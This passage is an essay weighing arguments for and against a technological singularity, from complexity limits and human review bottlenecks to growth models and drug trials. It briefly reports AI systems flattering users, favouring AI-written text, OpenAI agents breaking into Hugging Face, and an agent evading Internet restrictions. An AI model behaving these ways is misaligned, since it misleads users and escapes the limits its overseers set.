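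Walsh is surely right that no amount of intelligence will solve every problem. A superintelligent machine might be unable to break a good cipher, and it couldn't solve problems that mathematicians have proved undecidable. But human engineers face the same limits and have still transformed the world with solutions that were merely good enough. These limits would stop a singularity only if better technology required solving the hard cases, and complexity theory doesn't establish whether it does. Walsh says there is no reason to think that the limits of intelligence are close to the human level or far above it.

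### Can a computer model a mind at all?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith (2022) make the stronger claim that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, so no machine could ever start an intelligence explosion. They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body interacting with their surroundings. Anything that runs on a computer is a mathematical model, they say, and mathematics can't model complex systems well enough to reproduce their behaviour, because such systems keep changing their parts, their boundaries and how the parts interact. Records of past behaviour therefore don't reliably represent future behaviour, and a machine trained on those records will fail when something new happens.

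Landgrebe and Smith concluded that machines would not master human language, since a conversation can go in directions that no earlier conversation took. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after their book appeared. Chatbots still make mistakes that people wouldn't, but they can hold long conversations about subjects, and combinations of subjects, that nobody prepared them for. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that this isn't mastery. That depends on what "mastery" means, and a machine might accelerate technology without mastering language in their sense.

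Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weak where it moves from modelling a brain to reproducing what it does. An exact model of a particular brain may well be impossible, so their argument is a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's hopes of copying people's minds. But a system can do what a brain does without being a model of one, much as evolution produced brains without any mathematics. An imperfect model can also be very useful. The atmosphere is a complex system in their sense, yet weather forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which had learned from past weather records, beat the leading conventional forecast on most measures.

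Weather forecasting also supports part of their argument. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they make the forecast useless, so forecasting one more day ahead requires much better data and much more computation. Forecasters' computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while their forecasts have improved almost linearly.

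## Do human irrationality and slow judgement limit progress?

Human judgement may slow progress, as may the difficulty of the problems themselves. Knowledge and tools can double, but people still have to decide what to build, judge whether it works and choose to adopt it. Human brains don't improve every two years, and they make systematic errors. If each step forward needs some human judgement, progress could be no faster than that judgement, however good the tools become.

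Critics hint at this objection more often than they argue it in full. Aaronson comes fairly close to making it in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), where he sees human progress as "a few fragile and improbable victories" against a background of "malice, stupidity, and greed". But he mainly fears that human folly will destroy civilisation, which would end progress rather than slow it. Most of his numbered reasons for not worrying about the Singularity are different, such as the many easier questions that nobody can answer yet. An AI researcher writing for Scroll.in addresses speed more directly, observing that even the human brain, the most intelligent system we know of, has made only modest improvements in its own abilities.

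Kurzweil accepts that human thinking is limited. In *The Singularity Is Near* he calls much of it "derivative, petty, and circumscribed", and says the brain's basic operations are several million times slower than electronic circuits. He concludes that machines will take over most of the thinking. The disagreement is therefore about how much progress will depend on people until then, and for how long.

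### Too weak to understand themselves?

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter raised the more basic worry that human brains might, by bad luck, be "too weak to understand themselves", a line Modis repeats from Kurzweil's book. Hofstadter gave the example of a giraffe, whose brain is built much like ours but obviously can't understand itself.

In remarks collected in Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes*, Hofstadter doesn't see Gödel's theorem as an obstacle to understanding minds. The theorem shows that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. He thinks people could learn how brains work in general, much as they know how car engines work. Following every detail of one particular brain would be far harder, especially one's own.

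The limits of a single brain also matter less when thousands of people share the work. No engineer can picture all 208 billion transistors on a Blackwell chip, but teams design such chips by dividing them into parts. Deep learning has also produced capable machines without anyone first understanding the brain. But Hofstadter's worry could return in another form if human brains proved too weak to understand the machines people build, because people then couldn't judge the machines' work.

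### Misjudging exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000. In experiments like this, it wasn't unusual for two-thirds of participants to guess less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

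Later studies found the same bias outside the laboratory. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2009 that American households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans tended to think the number of cases was growing by equal steps. Telling them to avoid this mistake improved their estimates and increased their support for social distancing, so instruction can help, at least in some settings.

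Kurzweil uses this bias to explain why people don't believe him. In *The Singularity Is Near* he describes a man who sees lily pads covering less than 1 percent of his lake and goes on holiday. The pads double every few days, and seven doublings later they have covered the lake and killed his fish. Kurzweil says experts make the same mistake because they are absorbed in the difficulties of their current work. In 1990, for example, some biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it in 15 years. If output doubles each year, the job takes between 13 and 14 years.

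This explains how people could be wrong to doubt a singularity, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment, the right answer depended on the pattern continuing. Real growth often slows, and someone who guesses low because they expect that isn't making a mathematical mistake. Kurzweil also describes the opposite error, in which investors notice an exponential trend and expect too much of it too soon, as they did with railways in the 1830s and Internet companies in the late 1990s.

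People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth probably does little to slow research itself. Chip makers planned around the expected doublings, so their engineers didn't need an intuitive feel for exponential growth. The bias could do more harm among people who have to prepare for a technology, since they may see no reason to act until it is already spreading fast.

### Intelligence without rationality

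The psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes intelligence from rationality. Intelligence tests mostly measure how well people reason about a problem that someone else has set. Rationality also includes noticing when a problem needs careful thought, fitting beliefs to the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals.

In 1998 Stanovich and Richard West compared students' scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test that correlates strongly with intelligence, with their performance on several reasoning tasks. The correlations were roughly 0.35 to 0.5. A correlation of 0.4 means test scores account for only 16 percent of the variation in performance. Stanovich and West later found almost no relation between intelligence and some biases, including myside bias, the habit of judging evidence more kindly when it supports one's own opinion. In a 2012 study with Russell Meserve,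 they found that more intelligent students were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe they were less biased than other people.

Most of these studies tested university students, whose scores vary less than the whole population's, which tends to make correlations look smaller. Intelligence clearly helps with many reasoning problems, but a civilisation that doubled its intelligence wouldn't necessarily become twice as good at admitting mistakes or choosing sensible goals.

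Experts can also misjudge the tools that are supposed to speed them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent, but the tasks had taken 19 percent longer with AI. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown may be out of date. The programmers' misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because better tools don't make people better at estimating their own speed.

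### Resistance to new ideas

Scientists have long joked, after a remark by the physicist Max Planck, that science advances one funeral at a time. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in 2019 by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while active in research. After an eminent scientist died, former collaborators published less in that scientist's field, while researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 percent more. These researchers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

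Few of the stars could have blocked their rivals' grants or papers, so outsiders seem to have held back mostly because they were reluctant to challenge them. The modest 8 percent rise in outsiders' papers suggests that eminent scientists delay some new ideas, but not that they stop a field's progress.

Resistance to a new idea can also be reasonable, even when the idea is right. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists accepted it only in the 1960s. Wegener had no convincing explanation of what moved them, and the best evidence came later, from surveys of the ocean floor. For science to move faster, scientists would need to judge more quickly which ideas to reject as well as which to accept.

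### When checking becomes the slow step

Programming is the best place to see what happens when tools speed up and human judgement doesn't, because AI now writes code much faster than people can read it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked commits, the individual changes that developers save to a project, among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 percent, interactive agents brought the total gain to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent.

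According to MIT Sloan, the 180 percent increase in coding led to only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps on four large marketplaces, but no increase in total use. They attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks in the steps between writing code and releasing it. But total use may have stayed flat because people have limited time to spend on apps.

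*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average monthly output reached 2.09 times its earlier level by April 2026. Other things changed at the company over the same months, so the more cautious estimate is that AI itself raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

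The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests. The company coped mostly by automating reviews.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39 percent | about 21 percent |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19 percent | about 84 percent |

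The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. So the amount of careful judgement per person hardly changed. Because total volume tripled, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

The company could reduce human review, so it was not a fixed limit. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects, including code that will be hard to maintain. A company can therefore meet its target for several months before anyone knows whether reducing review caused problems.

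A larger survey suggests that automated review doesn't remove the burden on human reviewers. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and collected 2,590 survey responses. Of the respondents asked, 71 percent said their reviewing had shifted towards larger concerns such as design and intent, and 56 percent said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Developers who used AI to review code didn't report less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The most overloaded reviewers may have been the most likely to use AI, which would hide some of its benefit. Only 9 percent of the people contacted gave usable answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

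AI seems to remove the small errors and leave people with the questions that take longest to answer. The developers' preferred remedies included having authors check their own changes with AI before asking a colleague, which shifts the work to someone else without eliminating it.

### If people must do a tenth of the work

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people must do 10 percent of the work at their present speed. Machines do the rest s times as fast as before. The project then takes 10 + 90/s days, so the total speed-up is

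1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/s)

If the machines become 10 times faster, the project goes only 5.3 times as fast. If they become infinitely fast, it still takes ten days, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors.

| Share of work that stays human | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 100 times faster | Machines 1,000 times faster | No limit on machine speed |
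|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10 percent | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1 percent | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |

When humans still do part of the work, making fast machines even faster speeds up a project very little. If humans do a tenth of the work, raising machine speed from 100 to 1,000 times human speed makes the whole project less than 10 percent faster. Cutting the human share from 10 percent to 1 percent, with machines still at 100 times human speed, makes the project more than five times as fast.

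Applying the formula to the GitHub figures suggests that humans still do a large share of the work of producing software. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and releases became only 1.3 times as frequent, the human part would be about 64 percent of the original work. Even instant coding would then raise the number of releases by less than 60 percent. This is a rough illustration, because coding speed may not rise in proportion to the number of commits.

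The true limit might be lower still. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, extra AI would be useless without more human effort, just as extra left shoes are useless without more right ones. In the standard economic formula, the tenfold limit corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. At 0.25, with people again given a weight of 10 percent, the limit falls to about 2.2 times.

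Both calculations assume the division of labour stays the same, but it changes as machines get cheaper. A chemist who used to choose among ten candidate molecules might ask an AI system to test ten thousand and present the best ten. The chemist's decision takes as long as before but leads to a better molecule. Progress per human decision can therefore grow even if people never decide any faster, provided the system selects the right results to show them.

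### Progress despite irrational people

Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, even though the people responsible had the usual human biases. They didn't need to be especially rational, because a chip that fails its tests won't sell, whatever its designer believes. Experiments, markets and peer review let a community correct mistakes that its individual members would have kept making.

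Kurzweil makes a similar reply to Joel Cutcher-Gershenfeld, a researcher at MIT, who observed that institutions begin as solutions and later become obstacles. The American civil service, for example, replaced a corrupt system of patronage and then became a barrier to innovation. In *The Singularity Is Near* Kurzweil answers that institutions have always been conservative and that technology has accelerated anyway. People find ways around them, as they did when they used Internet calls to bypass telephone regulations. Investors lost fortunes on Internet shares, but he argues that even this didn't disturb the underlying trend, since Internet use grew smoothly through both boom and bust.

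This is a good answer to the claim that irrationality makes progress impossible, but a much weaker reason to expect acceleration, because correcting errors takes time. When computing power doubles every two years, a product that takes a year to test is half a doubling behind by the end. If computing power doubled every two months, the same product would be six doublings behind, with 1/64 the power of the latest equipment. Developers would have to either wait for the results or start using new technology before they knew whether the last version worked.

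Mistakes are also easiest to correct when they are obvious. A crashed program is easier to recognise than a poor research goal, whose harm may take decades to appear. So markets and experiments are likely to protect progress better in chips and software than in fields where nobody agrees on what success looks like.

### Can AI take over the judging?

Kurzweil's main answer is that people won't remain the slow step. He responds to the objection that change can't become too fast for humans to follow by saying that most thinking won't be biological by then. Machines don't get tired or worry about their reputations, and companies can run many copies of them at once. But the machines learned from human writing and from human ratings of their answers, so they could have picked up human faults.

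Several studies from 2025 found that language models show human biases. Yang Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 such biases, and the models behaved much as people do in nearly half of the tests. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on problems with a calculable answer, but was sometimes more biased on questions of judgement. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that language models giving moral advice were more biased than people towards doing nothing. The models' advice could also change when the same question was reworded so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings.

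Flattery is a more serious problem for a reviewer. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Yet participants rated these answers as better and trusted the flattering models more. Companies that train models on users' ratings therefore have an incentive to make them more flattering.

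AI systems may also judge each other's work too favourably. Walter Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of texts, including abstracts of scientific papers, and found that the models tended to prefer those written by other language models. If the same bias affects code review, AI reviewers would be too lenient towards AI-written code, which is what they now check most often.

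These experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and the newest ones may do better. Developers can measure a model's bias, train against it, and give the correction to every copy, which no one can do with scientists. But the copies also share any faults that remain. If three human reviewers each independently miss a fifth of the errors, all three will miss only 0.8 percent of them. Three copies of an AI reviewer with the same blind spot could all miss the same fifth. Using different models would help, though models trained on similar data may have similar blind spots.

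AI can already take over some of the slow steps, especially where a test shows whether the answer is right. It is less clear that AI can take over choosing goals and judging unfamiliar ideas, where its biases are harder to detect and people still disagree about the right answer.

### How long will people stay in the loop?

Organisations already differ on whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code. The volunteers behind the Debian operating system and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every change. Leaving people out may well make sense when mistakes are easy to reverse, but competition could push companies to do so even when they aren't, before there is good evidence that the machines' judgement is reliable.

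People may also slow a technology deliberately. Modis argues that society restrains runaway trends, partly without anyone intending it. He suggests that the environmentalists who fought nuclear energy in the 1980s may have been reacting to its rapid growth, since nuclear energy later made a comeback. His argument is hard to test, because almost any opposition to a new technology could count as an example. But slow judgement isn't always a defect, and people might prefer to keep it even if machines could manage without human involvement.

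Human judgement limits how fast technology can progress for as long as people remain involved, but not what it can eventually achieve. The speed limit depends on how much judgement each doubling requires. If each doubling needed a month of human work that couldn't overlap with the next, that month would rule out a finite-time singularity, just as Ord's minimum generation time does. Yet at that rate, the 30 doublings that Kurzweil needs between the early 2030s and 2045 would take only two and a half years. If each one needed a year, they would take until about 2062.

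## Would faster invention bring rapid change to the economy and society?

Even if AI research starts to accelerate by itself, the economy and society might not speed up with it. Kurzweil's Singularity requires new medicines, machines and ways of working to reach billions of people, and a delay in any one of these can delay the others. Scientists and economists have looked for signs of runaway growth in human affairs several times, and one group predicted a date for it that has passed.

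### A singularity due in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958. The estimates lay close to a simple curve, with a typical error of about 7 percent:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero late in 2026, so the curve has a finite-time singularity there. The three chose Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, although their fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

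Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that it speeds up the growth of human populations, because people can communicate and so cooperate against the hazards of nature. On that assumption, a larger population grows at a higher percentage rate, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), von Foerster didn't really believe in an infinite population and used the equation to get attention. He and his colleagues wanted governments to reduce the average family to just over two children.

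| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Start of 2026 | about 200 billion | 8.3 billion |

For decades, world population ran ahead of the prediction. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby reported this in 1987, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that it was still true in 1994. Population fell below the predicted curve soon afterwards, but its growth rate had fallen below the predicted rate much earlier. Growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s, when the curve required only about 1.5 percent. By 1980 the curve required 2.1 percent and actual growth was about 1.8 percent. Population stayed above the curve for another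 fifteen years only because of the lead it had built up.

Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the model's error to its lack of any limit on resources. That explanation seems wrong, because population growth slowed while people were becoming richer and better fed. Parents chose to have fewer children, and the world average is now about 2.2 per woman, close to what von Foerster's group had asked for. The same site shows that a similar curve with its singularity around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well, so a close fit doesn't determine the date precisely.

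### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered a better explanation of the curve in 1993. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so a larger population produces more inventions for each person to use. Through most of history, better technology mainly fed more people, who then invented more. In this model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, and Kremer found that this was roughly true from prehistory until well into the twentieth century.

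He also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their land areas, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five places, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

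In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a related model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. His model included random shocks, so it gave a range of dates for infinite output. The median was 2047, two years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Roodman didn't take the infinity literally. World output has grown more slowly since about 1970 than his model implied, which may be the same break that ended the population curve.

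The economist Robin Hanson treats the same history as a series of jumps, the last two being farming and industry. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he argues that a similar jump would make growth 60 to 250 times as fast. The world economy would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month" instead of about every 15 years. Dividing 15 years by his factors gives three weeks to three months, but the difference hardly matters because the estimate rests on only two earlier jumps.

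These fits are decent evidence that growth once led to faster growth, but they can't show that it still does, because that feedback loop depended on richer people having more children. An essay on the SSC Podcast (2019) suggests that AI could restore the loop if money can buy artificial researchers, since a richer world would then have more researchers.

### Is the economy approaching a singularity?

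Nordhaus, who had traced the cost of computing back to the nineteenth century, also identified signs of an approaching economic singularity in a study he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. If cheap information were replacing workers and other inputs, productivity growth should rise, capital should earn a growing share of income, and computers and software should make up more and more of that capital. Consumers should also shift their spending towards the products that improve fastest.

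Most of his tests came out negative. Productivity growth wasn't rising, and spending had tended to move towards services that improve slowly. Capital's share of American income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both grown, but so slowly that any singularity was many decades away. His data end before ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about AI that can do office work. The tests are still useful because they measure acceleration in the economy itself, and anyone can repeat them.

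### What stays hard to improve

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explain why fast progress in one industry may do little for the whole economy. They argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In the classic example, farmers became so productive that food got cheap, people spent their extra money on other things, and agriculture shrank to about 1 percent of the American economy. Further progress in farming now adds very little to total growth.

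The same would happen to computing if people didn't want much more of it as it got cheaper. The Australian economist John Quiggin made this point in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and he thinks it applies equally well to the AI boom. In the review, which he reposts in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he argued that technological change had become very slow outside computing and communications. He could download whole shelves of books in minutes, but he had waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship to bring one.

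According to Quiggin, the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is below 1, the share of spending that goes to computing falls as computing gets cheaper. If it is above 1, the share rises until computing dominates the economy.

For example, suppose computing makes up 10 percent of spending and a dollar buys 50 percent more of it each year, about the pace of AI chips. Suppose also that productivity in everything else rises by 2 percent a year and the total amount of labour and capital stays the same. The table shows computing's share of the economy and the economy's yearly growth under three elasticities.

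| Years from the start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% share, 6.0% growth | 10% share, 6.0% growth | 10% share, 6.0% growth |
| 5 | 4% share, 3.6% growth | 10% share, 6.0% growth | 23% share, 11.3% growth |
| 10 | 1.6% share, 2.6% growth | 10% share, 6.0% growth | 43% share, 20.5% growth |
| 20 | 0.2% share, 2.1% growth | 10% share, 6.0% growth | 84% share, 41.0% growth |

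After twenty years, a dollar buys about 3,300 times as much computing in all three cases. With an elasticity of 0.5, the cheaper computing by then adds almost nothing to economic growth. With 1.5, growth approaches 50 percent a year but never passes it, because the economy can't improve faster than its fastest-improving part. Quiggin conceded this limit in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), but thought a few years of 70 percent growth, the pace digital communications had reached around 1990, would still make most economic calculations irrelevant.

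When he reposted the piece in November 2026, Quiggin added that the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, which has kept information technology's share of the economy roughly constant. AI prices are now falling so fast that small differences in elasticity have large effects on spending. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of answering difficult science questions to a fixed standard falls about 13-fold a year. If the price of everything AI companies sell fell that fast, an elasticity of 1.1 would raise spending by 29 percent a year and an elasticity of 0.9 would cut it by 23 percent. In practice, many customers switch to newer, more expensive models, so the average price falls more slowly.

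Quiggin thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others unchanged. Investors would then lose most of the money they have put into data centres. In *AI Electricity use*, writing as John Q (2026), he says that AI currently uses rather little electricity, but that the growth needed to justify the AI companies' valuations would be "staggering".

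An important gap in his argument is that the elasticity can rise when computers become able to replace something new. For example, readers can now download Kurzweil's book in seconds, so computing eventually solved the delivery problem without making ships faster. An elasticity near 1 in the past reflects what computers could replace then, but believers in explosive growth expect AI to replace nearly all labour.

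### When companies can manufacture labour

In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for explosive growth, which they defined as growth about ten times as fast as today's, or roughly 30 percent a year. In a standard economic model, doubling the number of machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only about a quarter, because there is nobody to operate the extra machines. If AI and robots can do the workers' jobs, companies can double the workers along with the machines, and output doubles too. If the additional artificial workers also invent things, output would more than double. That would restore Kremer's loop, with factories instead of families supplying the new workers.

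Even without inventions, growth could be very fast. Suppose a set of machines that can do all kinds of work costs $100 and earns $40 a year after repairs. If the owners spend half of these earnings on more machines, the number of machines grows by 20 percent a year as long as there are enough materials, energy and customers.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Much of their case depends on AI replacing labour that broadly. If a tenth of essential work still needs people, the Aghion argument applies again, and growth slows as that tenth takes a rising share of spending.

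In 2026 Davidson and other economists added that different fields can reinforce each other. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let researchers test more software. Suppose software and hardware each feed back into themselves with a strength of 0.8, and each also helps the other with a strength of 0.3. Feedback is self-sustaining above 1, so neither would sustain itself alone, but together they have a strength of 1.1. An estimate based on AI software alone may therefore understate the total feedback. However, hardware depends on slow factories, so this kind of growth could be self-sustaining and still take decades.

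Some forecasts go much further. According to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, the scenario *AI 2040* has the world economy growing by 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter, accepts that superintelligence may come soon but finds these economics absurd. That reaction alone is a weak argument, since growth of 3 percent would have seemed absurd in 1700. A stronger objection is that people would have to rebuild power stations, ports and laws while the economy doubled every year.

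Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how such a boom might start. Someone asks an AI system to cure Alzheimer's disease and mass-produce the cure. That system pays a second to build a data centre, the second pays a third to mine copper, and the third pays a fourth for a power station. Nearly all the trading is between machines, so a shortage of human customers doesn't slow it. But the cure still has to work in patients' bodies, comply with property law and satisfy regulators. Technologik expects very high growth at some point but doubts that the wider economy will grow super-exponentially this decade.

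### What the 2026 figures show

So far the American economy has had an investment boom rather than an explosion in output. Powell, in *Dutch Disease and the Emasculation Risks of American AI*, cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that technology and AI investment contributed 1.1 percentage points of the economy's 2.3 percent growth in the first three quarters of 2026. J.P. Morgan Asset Management puts the contribution at 0.47 points after subtracting imported equipment. Both figures measure the building of data centres, which counts as output whether or not the centres earn back what they cost. Powell also argues that the boom raises the price of capital, electricity and engineers for everyone else, so some of this growth may have displaced growth in other industries.

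Productivity would be better evidence of what AI yields. American output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, about 1.5 percent from then until 2019, and roughly 2 percent since. Kurzweil expected so much wealth by 2040 that worries about American debt would look trivial. More than halfway to that date, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* asks whether any of this feels true. AI might explain some of the recent improvement, but productivity grew faster during the Internet boom.

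Many firms have adopted AI without changing much. Eurasia Review's *Moore's Law And The Price Of A Useful Answer* reports a survey finding that 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, though few had deployed autonomous agents widely. It also cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers, who resolved 15 percent more problems an hour with AI. The most experienced workers gained less, and the quality of their work fell slightly. A 15 percent gain is useful, but if every worker in the economy achieved it over ten years, annual productivity growth would rise by only about 1.4 percentage points.

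Statistics could also miss much of the change. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence told The Business Times' *虚实之间* that AI's benefits may hardly appear in national accounts for years. His example is a computer that costs as much as one did twenty years ago but does vastly more. The example is weak for the United States, where official price indexes adjust for improvements in computers, but free services and better medical care are harder to measure.

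Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, sees a more basic problem with GDP than its treatment of free services. Countries with higher GDP are nearly always better places to live, but he argues that this tells us little about which of two possible futures is more prosperous, and that we should often hope for the one in which GDP grows more slowly. The computing example with an elasticity of 0.5 illustrates how GDP can mislead, since growth falls back to 2.1 percent while computing becomes thousands of times cheaper. Ordinary growth therefore doesn't rule out a technological transformation, though it is evidence against claims that one has already reached the whole economy.

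Aaronson, who thought in 2008 that the Singularity was far off, now believes it has begun and is "wildly unevenly distributed". In a post quoted in Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he says he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again, but he still unloads his own dishwasher. Such unevenness may be normal. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* argues that a technology usually does little for an industry until it becomes good enough to be worth adopting. Productivity then jumps and soon levels off, as happened with electric power. Steady progress in AI could therefore cause sudden changes in one industry after another, while average productivity across the economy rises gradually.

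### Can thought replace experiments?

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He argued that a superhuman AI that read everything ever written about cancer still couldn't cure it, because much of the necessary information doesn't exist yet. To get that information, someone has to grow cells, treat patients and wait for the results. Simulations help only where scientists already know enough to simulate correctly, and scientists still have to check the simulations against the real world.

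Faster invention does little to speed a product's arrival when the later steps are slow, as the Covid-19 vaccines show. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. A machine that designed it instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months. But vaccines had usually taken years to develop, so money and urgency can shorten the steps after design too.

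Kelly's argument also concerns how long one discovery takes, which differs from how many arrive each year. A new drug typically takes about ten years to develop, mostly in trials, and around nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail. If AI chose candidates so well that only half failed, each drug would take nearly as long as before, but the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. This would be a large but one-time gain, because once every trial succeeds, better thinking can't produce more drugs without more trials.

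Amodei takes a similar middle position in a 2024 essay reposted by Brothers Judd. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as people, but rejects the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days, because the physical world takes time to respond. He guesses that such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 or 10. That tenfold speed-up would surely change human life, but it is far slower than the century of progress in an hour that Kurzweil imagined.

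AI's successes so far fit Kelly's view. Mathematics, which needs no laboratories, has changed fastest. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Claude then helped to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nothing comparable has happened in medicine. If AI-designed drugs begin to pass trials much more often than others, that will be good evidence that thought can replace some experiments, but the trials will take several years.

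### Choosing to go slower

People can also decide to slow down, as parents did when they ended von Foerster's curve. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed only to the first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment and agreed that pacing was needed.

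The pauses companies actually made in 2026 were shorter and narrower, and mostly followed accidents. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more training after an agent got around its Internet restrictions, and it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But by late November, Zvi was reporting that OpenAI had released two newer models. When capabilities double every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by about an eighth of a doubling.

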